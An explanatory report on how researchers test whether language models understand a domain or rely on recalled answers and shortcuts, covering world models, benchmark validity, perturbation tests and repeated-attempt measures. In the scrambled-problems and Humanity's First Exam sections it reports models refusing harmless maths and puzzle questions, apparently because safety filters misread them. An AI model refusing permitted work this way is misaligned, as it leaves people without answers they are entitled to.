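# Testing whether AI systems understand a domain or have memorised surface patterns

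## Why a high score can hide a missing model of the domain

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare their systems on benchmarks and most often report accuracy, the share of items that a system gets right. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a system earns a point when its final number matches the answer key. People usually want to conclude more from a high accuracy, for example that the system can reason about quantities and would cope with problems outside the set. That conclusion is justified only if the system arrived at its answers in the right way, which often can't be determined from accuracy alone.

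### Three routes to a right answer

Three systems may answer 7 to the question "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many does she have left?" for different reasons. One may have memorised the answer, meaning that it recalls it from training data rather than working it out. Another may subtract the smaller number from the larger whenever the words "gives away" appear. That rule relies on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in a dataset but does not make it right. A third may keep track of how many apples Anna has and how giving some away changes that number. This system has a small world model, an internal account of the states a domain can be in and the rules by which they change. A state is the set of facts about a situation that determine what can happen next, such as the number of apples Anna holds or the position of the pieces on a board.

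A test item might say that Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5, then ask how many she has left. A system that memorised the answer, one that subtracts the second number from the first, and one that tracks who has which apples will all answer 7, and all three may also get a thousand similar items right. If Anna starts with 13 apples instead, the memorised answer is wrong, but the other two systems still agree. If Anna has 12 apples and her brother gives away 5 of his own, the subtracting system says Anna has 7, while the tracking system correctly says 12. A benchmark can distinguish these systems only with items on which their answers differ, so adding more items like the first doesn't help.

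Recall is a serious possibility for language models because they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from enormous collections of text. Those collections can include benchmarks posted online. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It makes recall possible but does not prove that any particular answer was recalled.

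A model can score well by using shortcuts even if no test items leaked into its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. In datasets for language inference, for example, single words often gave away whether one sentence followed from another. A new test set does not expose a shortcut if its makers collected the items in the same way, because those items contain the same cue.

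Sometimes no test item can distinguish a system that models the domain from one that has memorised it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. The nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so the table is feasible, and its predictions are perfect. Li and colleagues find it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. They therefore say a network has a world model only if a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. Their definition leaves out the rules by which states change, which the definition above includes. In larger domains, a complete table is impossible. Chess has far more positions than any training set could hold, so a system that plays well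 in unfamiliar positions must be doing something besides looking them up. A high score is therefore stronger evidence against recall when less of the domain could have been memorised.

### A player that never looks at the board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, constructed a game in which a system with no world model scores almost perfectly on what this report calls the next-token test. Earlier researchers had used this test to judge sequence models, which learn to predict the next token (here, a move or a turn) from those before it. The test measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal in the true domain.

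In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping disks into a grid of seven columns, each of height *n*. The game continues after four in a row and ends when the grid is full, after 7*n* moves. A move is legal if the chosen column has room. The state is the seven column heights. The "model" picks one of the seven columns uniformly at random, regardless of earlier moves.

Suppose that every combination of column heights is equally likely. The height of any one column is then equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 values from 0 to *n*, and only the value *n* makes the column illegal. So the random pick is legal with probability

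1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1).

For *n* = 6, the height of an ordinary Connect-4 board, this comes to 6/7, or about 86%. For *n* = 1000 it is about 99.9%. The result depends little on the assumption about heights. If the positions come instead from complete games with the moves in random order, the figure for *n* = 6 is about 88%. Vafa and colleagues note that with *n* = 1000, more than 99% of positions have no full column, so any pick is legal.

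The score is high because a player who ignores the board will still usually make a legal move. When six of the seven columns are full, a random pick is legal only one time in seven, but such positions are a tiny fraction of the total and barely affect the average. One precaution is to report what a player who can't see the board would score, and to count only the system's excess over that. This helps against blind strategies that somebody has thought of, but less against those a network may have learned on its own.

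Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model generates exactly the sequences the domain allows if, after every legal sequence, it gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal move. But a model can score within a tenth of a percentage point of perfect and carry no information about the state.

A random picker is contrived, but trained models raise the same difficulty. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan. The networks proposed legal turns almost 100% of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output looked little like Manhattan. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside one of these networks and found an accurate map, so a poor map reconstructed from output does not prove that a network lacks an accurate one.

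### Exams built for people

Many benchmark questions come from school examinations, professional licensing tests and mathematics competitions. Teachers trust a short exam because people go wrong in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one haiku is enough to reveal it. That person's answers are wrong but coherent. They agree with one another because they all come from one account of the domain.

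*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal condition for when passing a test shows understanding. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant string, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation a person could hold is correct everywhere if it is correct on those questions. A good exam contains a keystone, so a person who passes has understood the concept.

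Machines have their own set of possible interpretations, *F*ₗ. If that set includes a function that matches the correct interpretation, *f*\*, on the keystone questions but differs from it elsewhere, a machine can pass the exam and still misuse the concept in ways that no human who passed would. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the exam is a valid test for machines if *F*ₗ is the same as the human set, *F*ₕ. A weaker condition is enough, which is that every incorrect interpretation in *F*ₗ gets at least one keystone question wrong. Either condition needs experimental evidence, and the exam's long record with human candidates doesn't provide it.

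A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source, but it may not be able to do the other things that a person with that score could do.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a test designed for people may not measure the same trait in an AI system. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They want evidence of measurement invariance before anyone compares two groups on a test. This means that test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can check this by estimating how strongly each question tracks the trait in each group. The argument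 is strongest for personality and intelligence tests, where a score has little meaning apart from the human trait behind it. It applies less to chemistry questions, because an answer is right or wrong whoever gives it. Sühr and colleagues also accept that comparisons with people can be informative.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names promise

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. They say a good test must have construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. A benchmark for "reasoning" has high construct validity if systems that score well on it also reason well.

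*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of whether language model benchmarks measure what they claim to. From 46,114 articles from leading conferences, the review selected 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark, and 29 expert reviewers read them. About 78% of these articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. 38.2% of the benchmarks used questions from human exams or other existing material.

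When a benchmark borrows questions from an existing test, the way that test was designed affects what the scores mean. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME therefore does not predict performance on the same problems with larger numbers. Borrowed questions are also more likely to have appeared in training data. GSM8K's questions were newly written, but Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised its scores over time, since models did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems. They still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they doubt broader claims that it measures "logical reasoning".

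This review's figures show that, for close to half of the benchmarks, readers can judge what the test measures only by its name. They do not support the much harsher verdict in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which cites the review to argue that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

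Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" measure separate abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. If the abilities are separate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Instead, the rankings often agreed as well across the two labels as within them. The same held for single questions. Desai and colleagues predicted each model's right and wrong answers on a pair of benchmarks, first from one shared ability and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities helped no more for pairs with one benchmark of each label, where it improved the prediction by 0.011, than for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, where the gain was 0.016, on a scale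 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, sharing a scoring format (such as multiple choice, or free answers graded by another model) predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did.

Knowledge and reasoning roughly correspond to recalling an answer and working it out, so it is a problem that their benchmarks cannot be told apart in this way. This may be because stronger models tend to be better at everything, and two distinct skills that improve together will produce matching rankings. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability. Their result means that a benchmark's label is poor evidence of how models reach their answers, but it does not show that they reach them the same way on both kinds of benchmark.

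### A working sense of "understanding"

For testing purposes, a system understands a domain to the degree that it can use the domain's structure to get things right where recall and shortcuts would fail. A system may understand chess well but street maps hardly at all. The evidence for understanding is what the system can do, especially in unfamiliar situations. None of these tests addresses consciousness, which the word "understanding" often brings into the discussion.

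Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reach a similar position from philosophy. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels: forming a concept that unites many descriptions of one thing, linking concepts into facts about the world and tracking changes in those facts, and finding a principle that generates many facts at once. In their account, the higher levels do not replace the lower ones. One model can hold verbatim text, rough rules of thumb and a compact general procedure, and may use different mechanisms for different questions. A single verdict of "memorised" or "understood" for a whole model will therefore usually be wrong, and the question is better asked about particular answers.

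Recall alone cannot explain some achievements. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood since 1859. He found it with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. No proof existed for a model to recall, and relying on cues that merely tend to accompany right answers would not get an invalid step past a proof checker. Memory surely contributed, since the proof draws on published theorems, but Alpöge, Claude or both had to combine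 them in a new way.

Systems that succeed in this way also make mistakes on easy problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary problems written in families of four close variants. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly at a single attempt. When a family counted only if a model answered every variant correctly on every repeat, their average fell to 85.8%. The problems were chosen because at least one model had already got them wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers across all the models involved images, so some of the mistakes come from misreading an image rather than from faulty reasoning. Even so, the best five solved every family at least once when allowed several tries, so they had the ability but did not always use it. Tests of a capable system therefore need to establish both which structure it has learned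 and how reliably it uses that structure.

Researchers have devised tests to distinguish between the three routes. In some, they reword a question without changing how to solve it. In others, they change the problem so that a remembered answer becomes wrong, or remove information needed to work out the answer. They can also compare a model's explanation of a concept with its judgments about examples and its attempts to use the concept. In games and street maps, where the true states are known, they can check whether a model recognises two situations as the same, and search for legal sequences that cause it to make mistakes. Other researchers look for the state in the model's internal activity, or train the model on a few new examples and examine what it infers from them.

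## Changing the wording while the method of solution stays the same

A perturbation test changes an item in a controlled way and compares a system's answers before and after. The mildest edits change only a problem's names, numbers, phrasing or layout. Anyone who can work out how many apples Anna has left can also work out how many pears Boris has left, so a system that understands the problem should solve both versions. If it solves the published version but fails the edited one, it may have recalled the published one.

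Changing the names in a question doesn't change the correct answer, so a system that has memorised the original may still match the renamed version to it and answer correctly. Changing the numbers usually makes the memorised answer wrong. However, neither edit exposes a system that subtracts whenever "gives away" appears. Good results on reworded questions are therefore evidence against recall, but only weak evidence against shortcuts.

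### How a template produces new questions

Researchers can reword questions by hand, but with a template they can generate thousands of versions and compute the right answer to each. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 100 questions from GSM8K. In one of these questions, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total number of toys to 62. How many balls were in the tube? The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. They turned this question into a template in five steps.

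1. Replace the details that can vary with variables, such as a person's name, the number of blocks *x*, of animals *y*, of rings *z*, and the total *t*.
2. Give each variable a range. Here *x*, *y* and *z* lie between 5 and 100, the number of balls between 85 and 200, and *t* between 100 and 500.
3. State the conditions that keep the question sensible. The four kinds of toy must add up to *t*. In other templates one number must divide another, so that the answer is whole.
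4. Write the answer as a formula, *t* − (*x* + *y* + *z*).
5. Draw values that meet the conditions and fill them in. With 40 blocks, 25 animals, 12 rings and a total of 177, the answer is 100.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that no original values remained in a template's text and that the formula produced the original answer when given the original numbers. They read ten random versions of each template and later reread every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

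### The results of 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues used the 50 versions of each question to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, which they compared with the 100 originals. They tested 25 models, four from OpenAI and 21 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model eight solved examples before the question, and the model wrote out its working.

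Scores varied between sets, with the best and worst more than 12 percentage points apart for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 points apart for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The average was usually lower than the score on the originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Scores varied less and stayed closer to the original result when only the names changed than when the numbers changed.

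Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

Some of the published figures are probably copying errors. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B scored 61% and 74% on the originals, yet both are listed with an average of 74.6% on the new versions and identical standard deviations. Several pairs of Gemma models match in the same way.

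### Chance and larger numbers

An early criticism, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, begins by estimating how much a score on 100 questions varies by chance. If a model answers each of *N* questions correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number it gets right has variance *Np*(1 − *p*). For *N* = 100 and *p* = 0.88, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval around Phi-3.5-mini's 88% runs from roughly 80% to 93%, which includes its average of 82.1% on the new versions.

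The spread among the 50 sets is also unsurprising. If every question had the same 82.1% chance of being answered correctly, the standard deviation would be 3.8 points. The measured value was 3.4, which is smaller because a model gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this analysis treats a model's answers like flips of a biased coin. They argue that a true reasoner should get the same result on every renamed version of a question as on the original, so its total score should hardly vary. Gemma2-9B's score varied more than this even when only names changed, so harder arithmetic could not be the cause. They accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

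This reply shows that Gemma2-9B was not a perfectly consistent reasoner, but the critics had not said it was. Careless slips make scores vary in both directions, whereas recall should make scores higher on the published questions than on versions no model has seen. With only 100 published questions, a gap of five or six points is hard to tell from chance.

A real gap could also arise because the new versions involve harder arithmetic. The toy template produces larger sums than its original question, which it cannot reproduce because 62 lies outside the range for the total and 14 outside the range for the balls. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts used a separate test of addition to estimate how much this matters. It estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% of the time with ranges nearer the original.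 That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. However, the estimated difference for Llama3-8B was only 0.8 points, and this is one template out of a hundred.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked the calculations that Gemma2-9B wrote in its answers, and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by a little over two percentage points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight.

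Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined both objections by rerunning 20 of the open-weight models. They estimated how replacing an original question with a new version changed the chance of a correct answer. They allowed each template its own level of difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

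The numbers in the new versions were indeed larger overall. To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues measured the numerical load of a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The original toy question has a load of log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62, or about 5.1, while the version with 40, 25, 12 and 177 has a load of about 6.3. After they accounted for load, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

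Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models the solved examples in other formats. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably calculation. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the drop appeared only with the standard GSM8K examples, and larger numbers had little effect on either model. The only explanation the researchers found for these two models' drops was patterns learned from training data.

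So the original data contain a sign of memorisation, but it is clear in only two of the 20 models. More of the models may show the effect, since a significance test on 100 templates can easily miss a difference of a few points. All 20 models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

### Clauses that make no difference

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such clauses reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Several models did no better after seeing eight solved versions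 of the same question without the extra clause.

Adding a clause leaves the method of solution unchanged only if the clause is irrelevant, and that is open to dispute. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. On these, the models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117 of the questions. It rejected, for example, a remark that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers rather than three-pointers, which plausibly changes the points total. On the accepted questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

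The same version of GPT-4o was already available to Mirzadeh and colleagues in 2024, so better training cannot explain why its drop in accuracy vanished, and the difference came from the clauses. If a teacher mentions that some kiwis are small, a pupil might well suppose the remark is there for a reason.

This doesn't refute the original result. GPT-5.5 is also a language model, and may call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that other models misread it. A second model, Claude Opus, passed 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, though the drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever model selected the clauses. Some of the original mistakes were also indefensible. In one question, a shopper buys school supplies at stated current prices, and an added clause mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The question asks what the shopper should pay now, but o1-preview subtracted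 10%.

### Scrambled competition problems

Tests on more recent models use harder problems and stranger edits. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, leaving the mathematics and the answers unchanged. Some replace words, for instance with their opposites, and supply definitions that restore the meaning. Others reverse the word order, interleave two problems letter by letter, or write the text back and forth across a grid. If the model needs a rule to recover the text, the prompt (the input to the model) explains it in plain English.

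OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Some open-weight models did far worse, with average drops of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. These refusals are not evidence of how the model solves mathematics problems.

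Most of the other losses come from transformations that break words into letters or rearrange them in space. All the models did fairly well when words were replaced, which is the closest this benchmark comes to ordinary rewording. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, and 65% when the same text ran up and down columns. Memorisation can't explain that difference, since the underlying problems are identical. Language models receive text as tokens that often span several letters, and a vertical layout breaks these up.

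Unscrambling also takes up space in the model's working, which can itself reduce accuracy. Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model they tried, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, was less accurate on the last problem when it had to solve others first.

A small drop also doesn't rule out recall. A model that has recovered the original text can still remember the answer, and the problems from both years were public well before GPT-5.4 appeared. The benchmark shows that strong models no longer depend on the usual presentation of a problem. Testing whether they depend on having seen the problem would require changing the numbers as well.

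### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

So far these comparisons have mostly concerned average accuracy, which does not distinguish a model that fails the same tenth of the questions every time from one that slips on any question one time in ten. Repeated attempts do. Researchers use three measures:

- **pass@1** is the probability that a single attempt is correct.
- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.
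- **pass^k** is the probability that all *k* attempts are correct.

Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a question and *c* of them are correct. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Then

pass@1 = *c*/*n*

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

If five of six attempts are correct, pass@1 is 83%. Any four attempts must include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts avoid the wrong one, so pass^4 is 33%.

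Both measures extend to a family of variants. Family pass@k is the probability of at least one success when the model makes *k* attempts at every variant. Family pass^k is the probability that all of those attempts succeed, which is the product of the variants' pass^k values. With four variants and *k* = 4, all 16 answers must be correct. A model that is perfect on three variants and correct in five of six attempts at the fourth has a family pass^4 of 33%.

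Kelly and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built Humanity's First Exam around this last measure. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, and each model made six attempts at every prompt. One family uses pictures of multicoloured lettering. One prompt asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, another for that of the third letter, and another for the colours of the vowels, so the task is the same although the answers differ. On family pass^4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, the five best models averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

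### Whether the errors cluster

Family pass^4 is inevitably lower than pass@1, because it requires 16 correct answers instead of one. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 was 97.8%. If its errors had all been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in some families.

The failures cluster mainly on particular prompts. If errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 on a single prompt would be 0.978⁴, or 91.5%, but it was 97.5%. The model got most prompts right on every attempt and a few wrong on nearly every attempt. The difficult prompts cluster much less by family. If the four prompts in a family were independent of each other, the model would get all four right on every attempt in 0.975⁴, or about 90.4%, of families. If the failures were concentrated in as few families as possible, that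 share could reach 97.5%. The measured share is much closer to the 90.4% expected under independence. The same calculation gives similar results for weaker models.

| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 if all 16 attempts were independent | Family pass^4 if the four prompts were independent | Measured family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
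| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59.4% | 63.0% |

Kelly and colleagues found that, for the top 12 models, the measured figure was 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would be if the result on each prompt were independent of the others. A model that fails one prompt is therefore only slightly more likely to fail its variants.

In 61% to 85% of the families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it had trouble with exactly one of the four prompts and solved the other three on all six attempts. A model that lacked the ability being tested would instead tend to fail all four, and a model that could solve only a wording it remembered would tend to fail three.

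Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three prompts in only 11 of 324 attempts combined. The variant passed a manual check for ambiguity, but something in it is evidently hard for models in general. An error shared by so many models is unlikely to come from what one of them happened to memorise.

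### Poor eyesight and careless work

The types of error fit this reading. Kelly and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, classify the wrong answers, and it labelled 73% of them as visual errors. Most of these were misjudged positions or directions (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounts of objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the models under test, but a second model from another company classified 72% of the wrong answers as visual errors. A system that miscounts overlapping keys in a picture may still understand counting.

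Extra reasoning before the answer helps with some errors but not others. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. So on the mathematical and rule-following tasks, the model mostly had a workable method but applied it unreliably at low effort. On visual tasks, more reasoning can't do much if the model has misread the picture.

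Some of the failures are unrelated to problem solving. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, and a single refusal makes the whole family count as failed. Without this penalty, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

The scores also depend on how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed, the first prompt in a family, only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and they applied a similar filter to the variants. The scores therefore describe tasks chosen to expose weaknesses, and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably score higher than 92.4% on a random sample of simple questions. The share of perception errors likewise depends on how many picture questions survived the filter, and 79 of the 136 families include images. The selection affects comparisons between models less, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished.

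There is no human figure for family pass^4. People solved the final seeds 90.8% of the time, with one attempt each and no calculator. Kelly and colleagues had already dropped the seeds that fewer than three of four people solved. Most of the top models' pass@1 scores are higher than 90.8%. People make slips on problems they understand, so an occasional failure can't show on its own that a model lacks understanding.

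Humanity's First Exam is also poorly suited to detecting recall, because its seeds were new. GSM-Symbolic compared published questions with unpublished versions, but models should not have seen either the seeds or the variants in Humanity's First Exam, and they did about equally well on both. Memorisation does show in 8% of the wrong answers, where the model answered the familiar version of a question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Those questions need a different solution from the one the model remembered, so they test recall much better than questions with only new names or a new layout.

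## Changing the problem so that a remembered answer fails

It is a bad sign if a system changes its answer when a question is only reworded, or repeats its answer when an edit changes the facts and therefore the right answer, as when Anna starts with 13 apples instead of 12.

A system that understands nothing can pass either test alone. It could pass one by always answering 7, and the other by answering 7 to the published text and 8 to any other text.

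| Question | Right answer | Always answers 7 | Answers 8 to any new text | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left? | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Anna gives away 5 of her 12 apples. How many remain? | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Anna has 13 apples and gives away 5. How many are left? | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The first system passes when the wording changes but fails when the number changes, and the second does the opposite. Only the system that subtracts gets all three questions right.

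A wrong answer to the third question suggests recall only if it is 7, the old answer. A system that answers 9 has probably just made a mistake. A fall in accuracy on altered questions therefore reflects both recall and ordinary errors, so it helps to count how often the system gives the old answer.

### Both edits on the same questions

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit to 250 GSM8K problems, in English and ten other languages. They tested three open-weight reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, but these sometimes gave the right answer even when the researchers suppressed the working, so they had either computed the answer internally or remembered it.

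To find out which, Liu and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly, without writing out any working, in at least one of ten attempts. A program then changed one number in each question, usually by 1 or 2. Separately, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased each question without changing its numbers. The 32-billion-parameter model's results were as follows.

| Language and condition | Old answer after a number changed | Right answer after a paraphrase |
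|---|---|---|
| English, no working | 32% | 81% |
| English, with working | 20% | 99% |
| Swahili, no working | 37% | 83% |
| Swahili, with working | 22% | 92% |

The first column overstates recall, because about a tenth of the number changes did not change the correct answer. For example, a farmer who packs eggs in boxes of ten needs five boxes for either 43 or 44 eggs. Recall could therefore explain only roughly ten points of the English figure with working.

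Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recompute them. Their measure for the changed questions supports only part of this conclusion, because it records whether the model repeated the old answer, not whether the new answer was right. The imaginary system that answers 8 to any new text would score perfectly on it. The paraphrase results rule out anything that crude, but they don't show how often the models solved the changed problem.

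### Small edits that leave the cue in place

Changing a number in a problem can expose a memorised answer, but a model that subtracts whenever it sees "gives away" can still get the new problem right. To catch that shortcut, an edit has to keep the phrase but change the answer so that subtracting is wrong. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made edits of this kind by hand for ten language datasets.

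A contrast set is a sample of items within a small distance of an original test item, usually chosen so that their right answers differ from the original's. No formula measures distance between sentences well, so experts on each dataset judged what counted as a small edit. They needed one to three minutes per item for most datasets. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. When the right answers differ, a model that relies on a cue common to both versions will give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

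Altered items may simply be harder than the originals, which is the main objection to every test of this kind. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by answering at least 100 original items and 100 edited ones themselves. Nobody answered items they had written.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
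| Perspectrum (does an argument support a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (whom or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (apply a described effect to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People's scores fell less than the models' on all four. On Quoref they still fell 6.8 points, so harder items probably explain some of the model's 15-point drop.

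The clearest shortcut was found in a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of original sentences and 46.0% of edited ones, but it got both sentences in a pair right only 17.3% of the time. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The parser's choice evidently depended mostly on how well "with" fits each of the two earlier words, and little on what came after.

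These models are now outdated, and researchers had trained each of them on the dataset's own training items, which gave it every chance to learn the dataset's cues. Gardner and colleagues also point out that failing a contrast set shows that a model has the wrong rule, but passing doesn't rule this out, because the model may still go wrong on neighbouring items that the set doesn't include.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

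Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of a task instead of the facts in an item. They treat a task as a function *f*_w(*x*), which gives the answer to an input *x* under conditions *w*. In ordinary addition, *w* includes the use of base 10. Changing the base to 9 keeps the method of adding and carrying but changes most of the answers.

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the number after 8 is written 10. In the sum 27 + 35, the final digits 7 and 5 add up to twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer ends in 3 and the 1 is carried. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A system repeating memorised base-10 sums would output 62.

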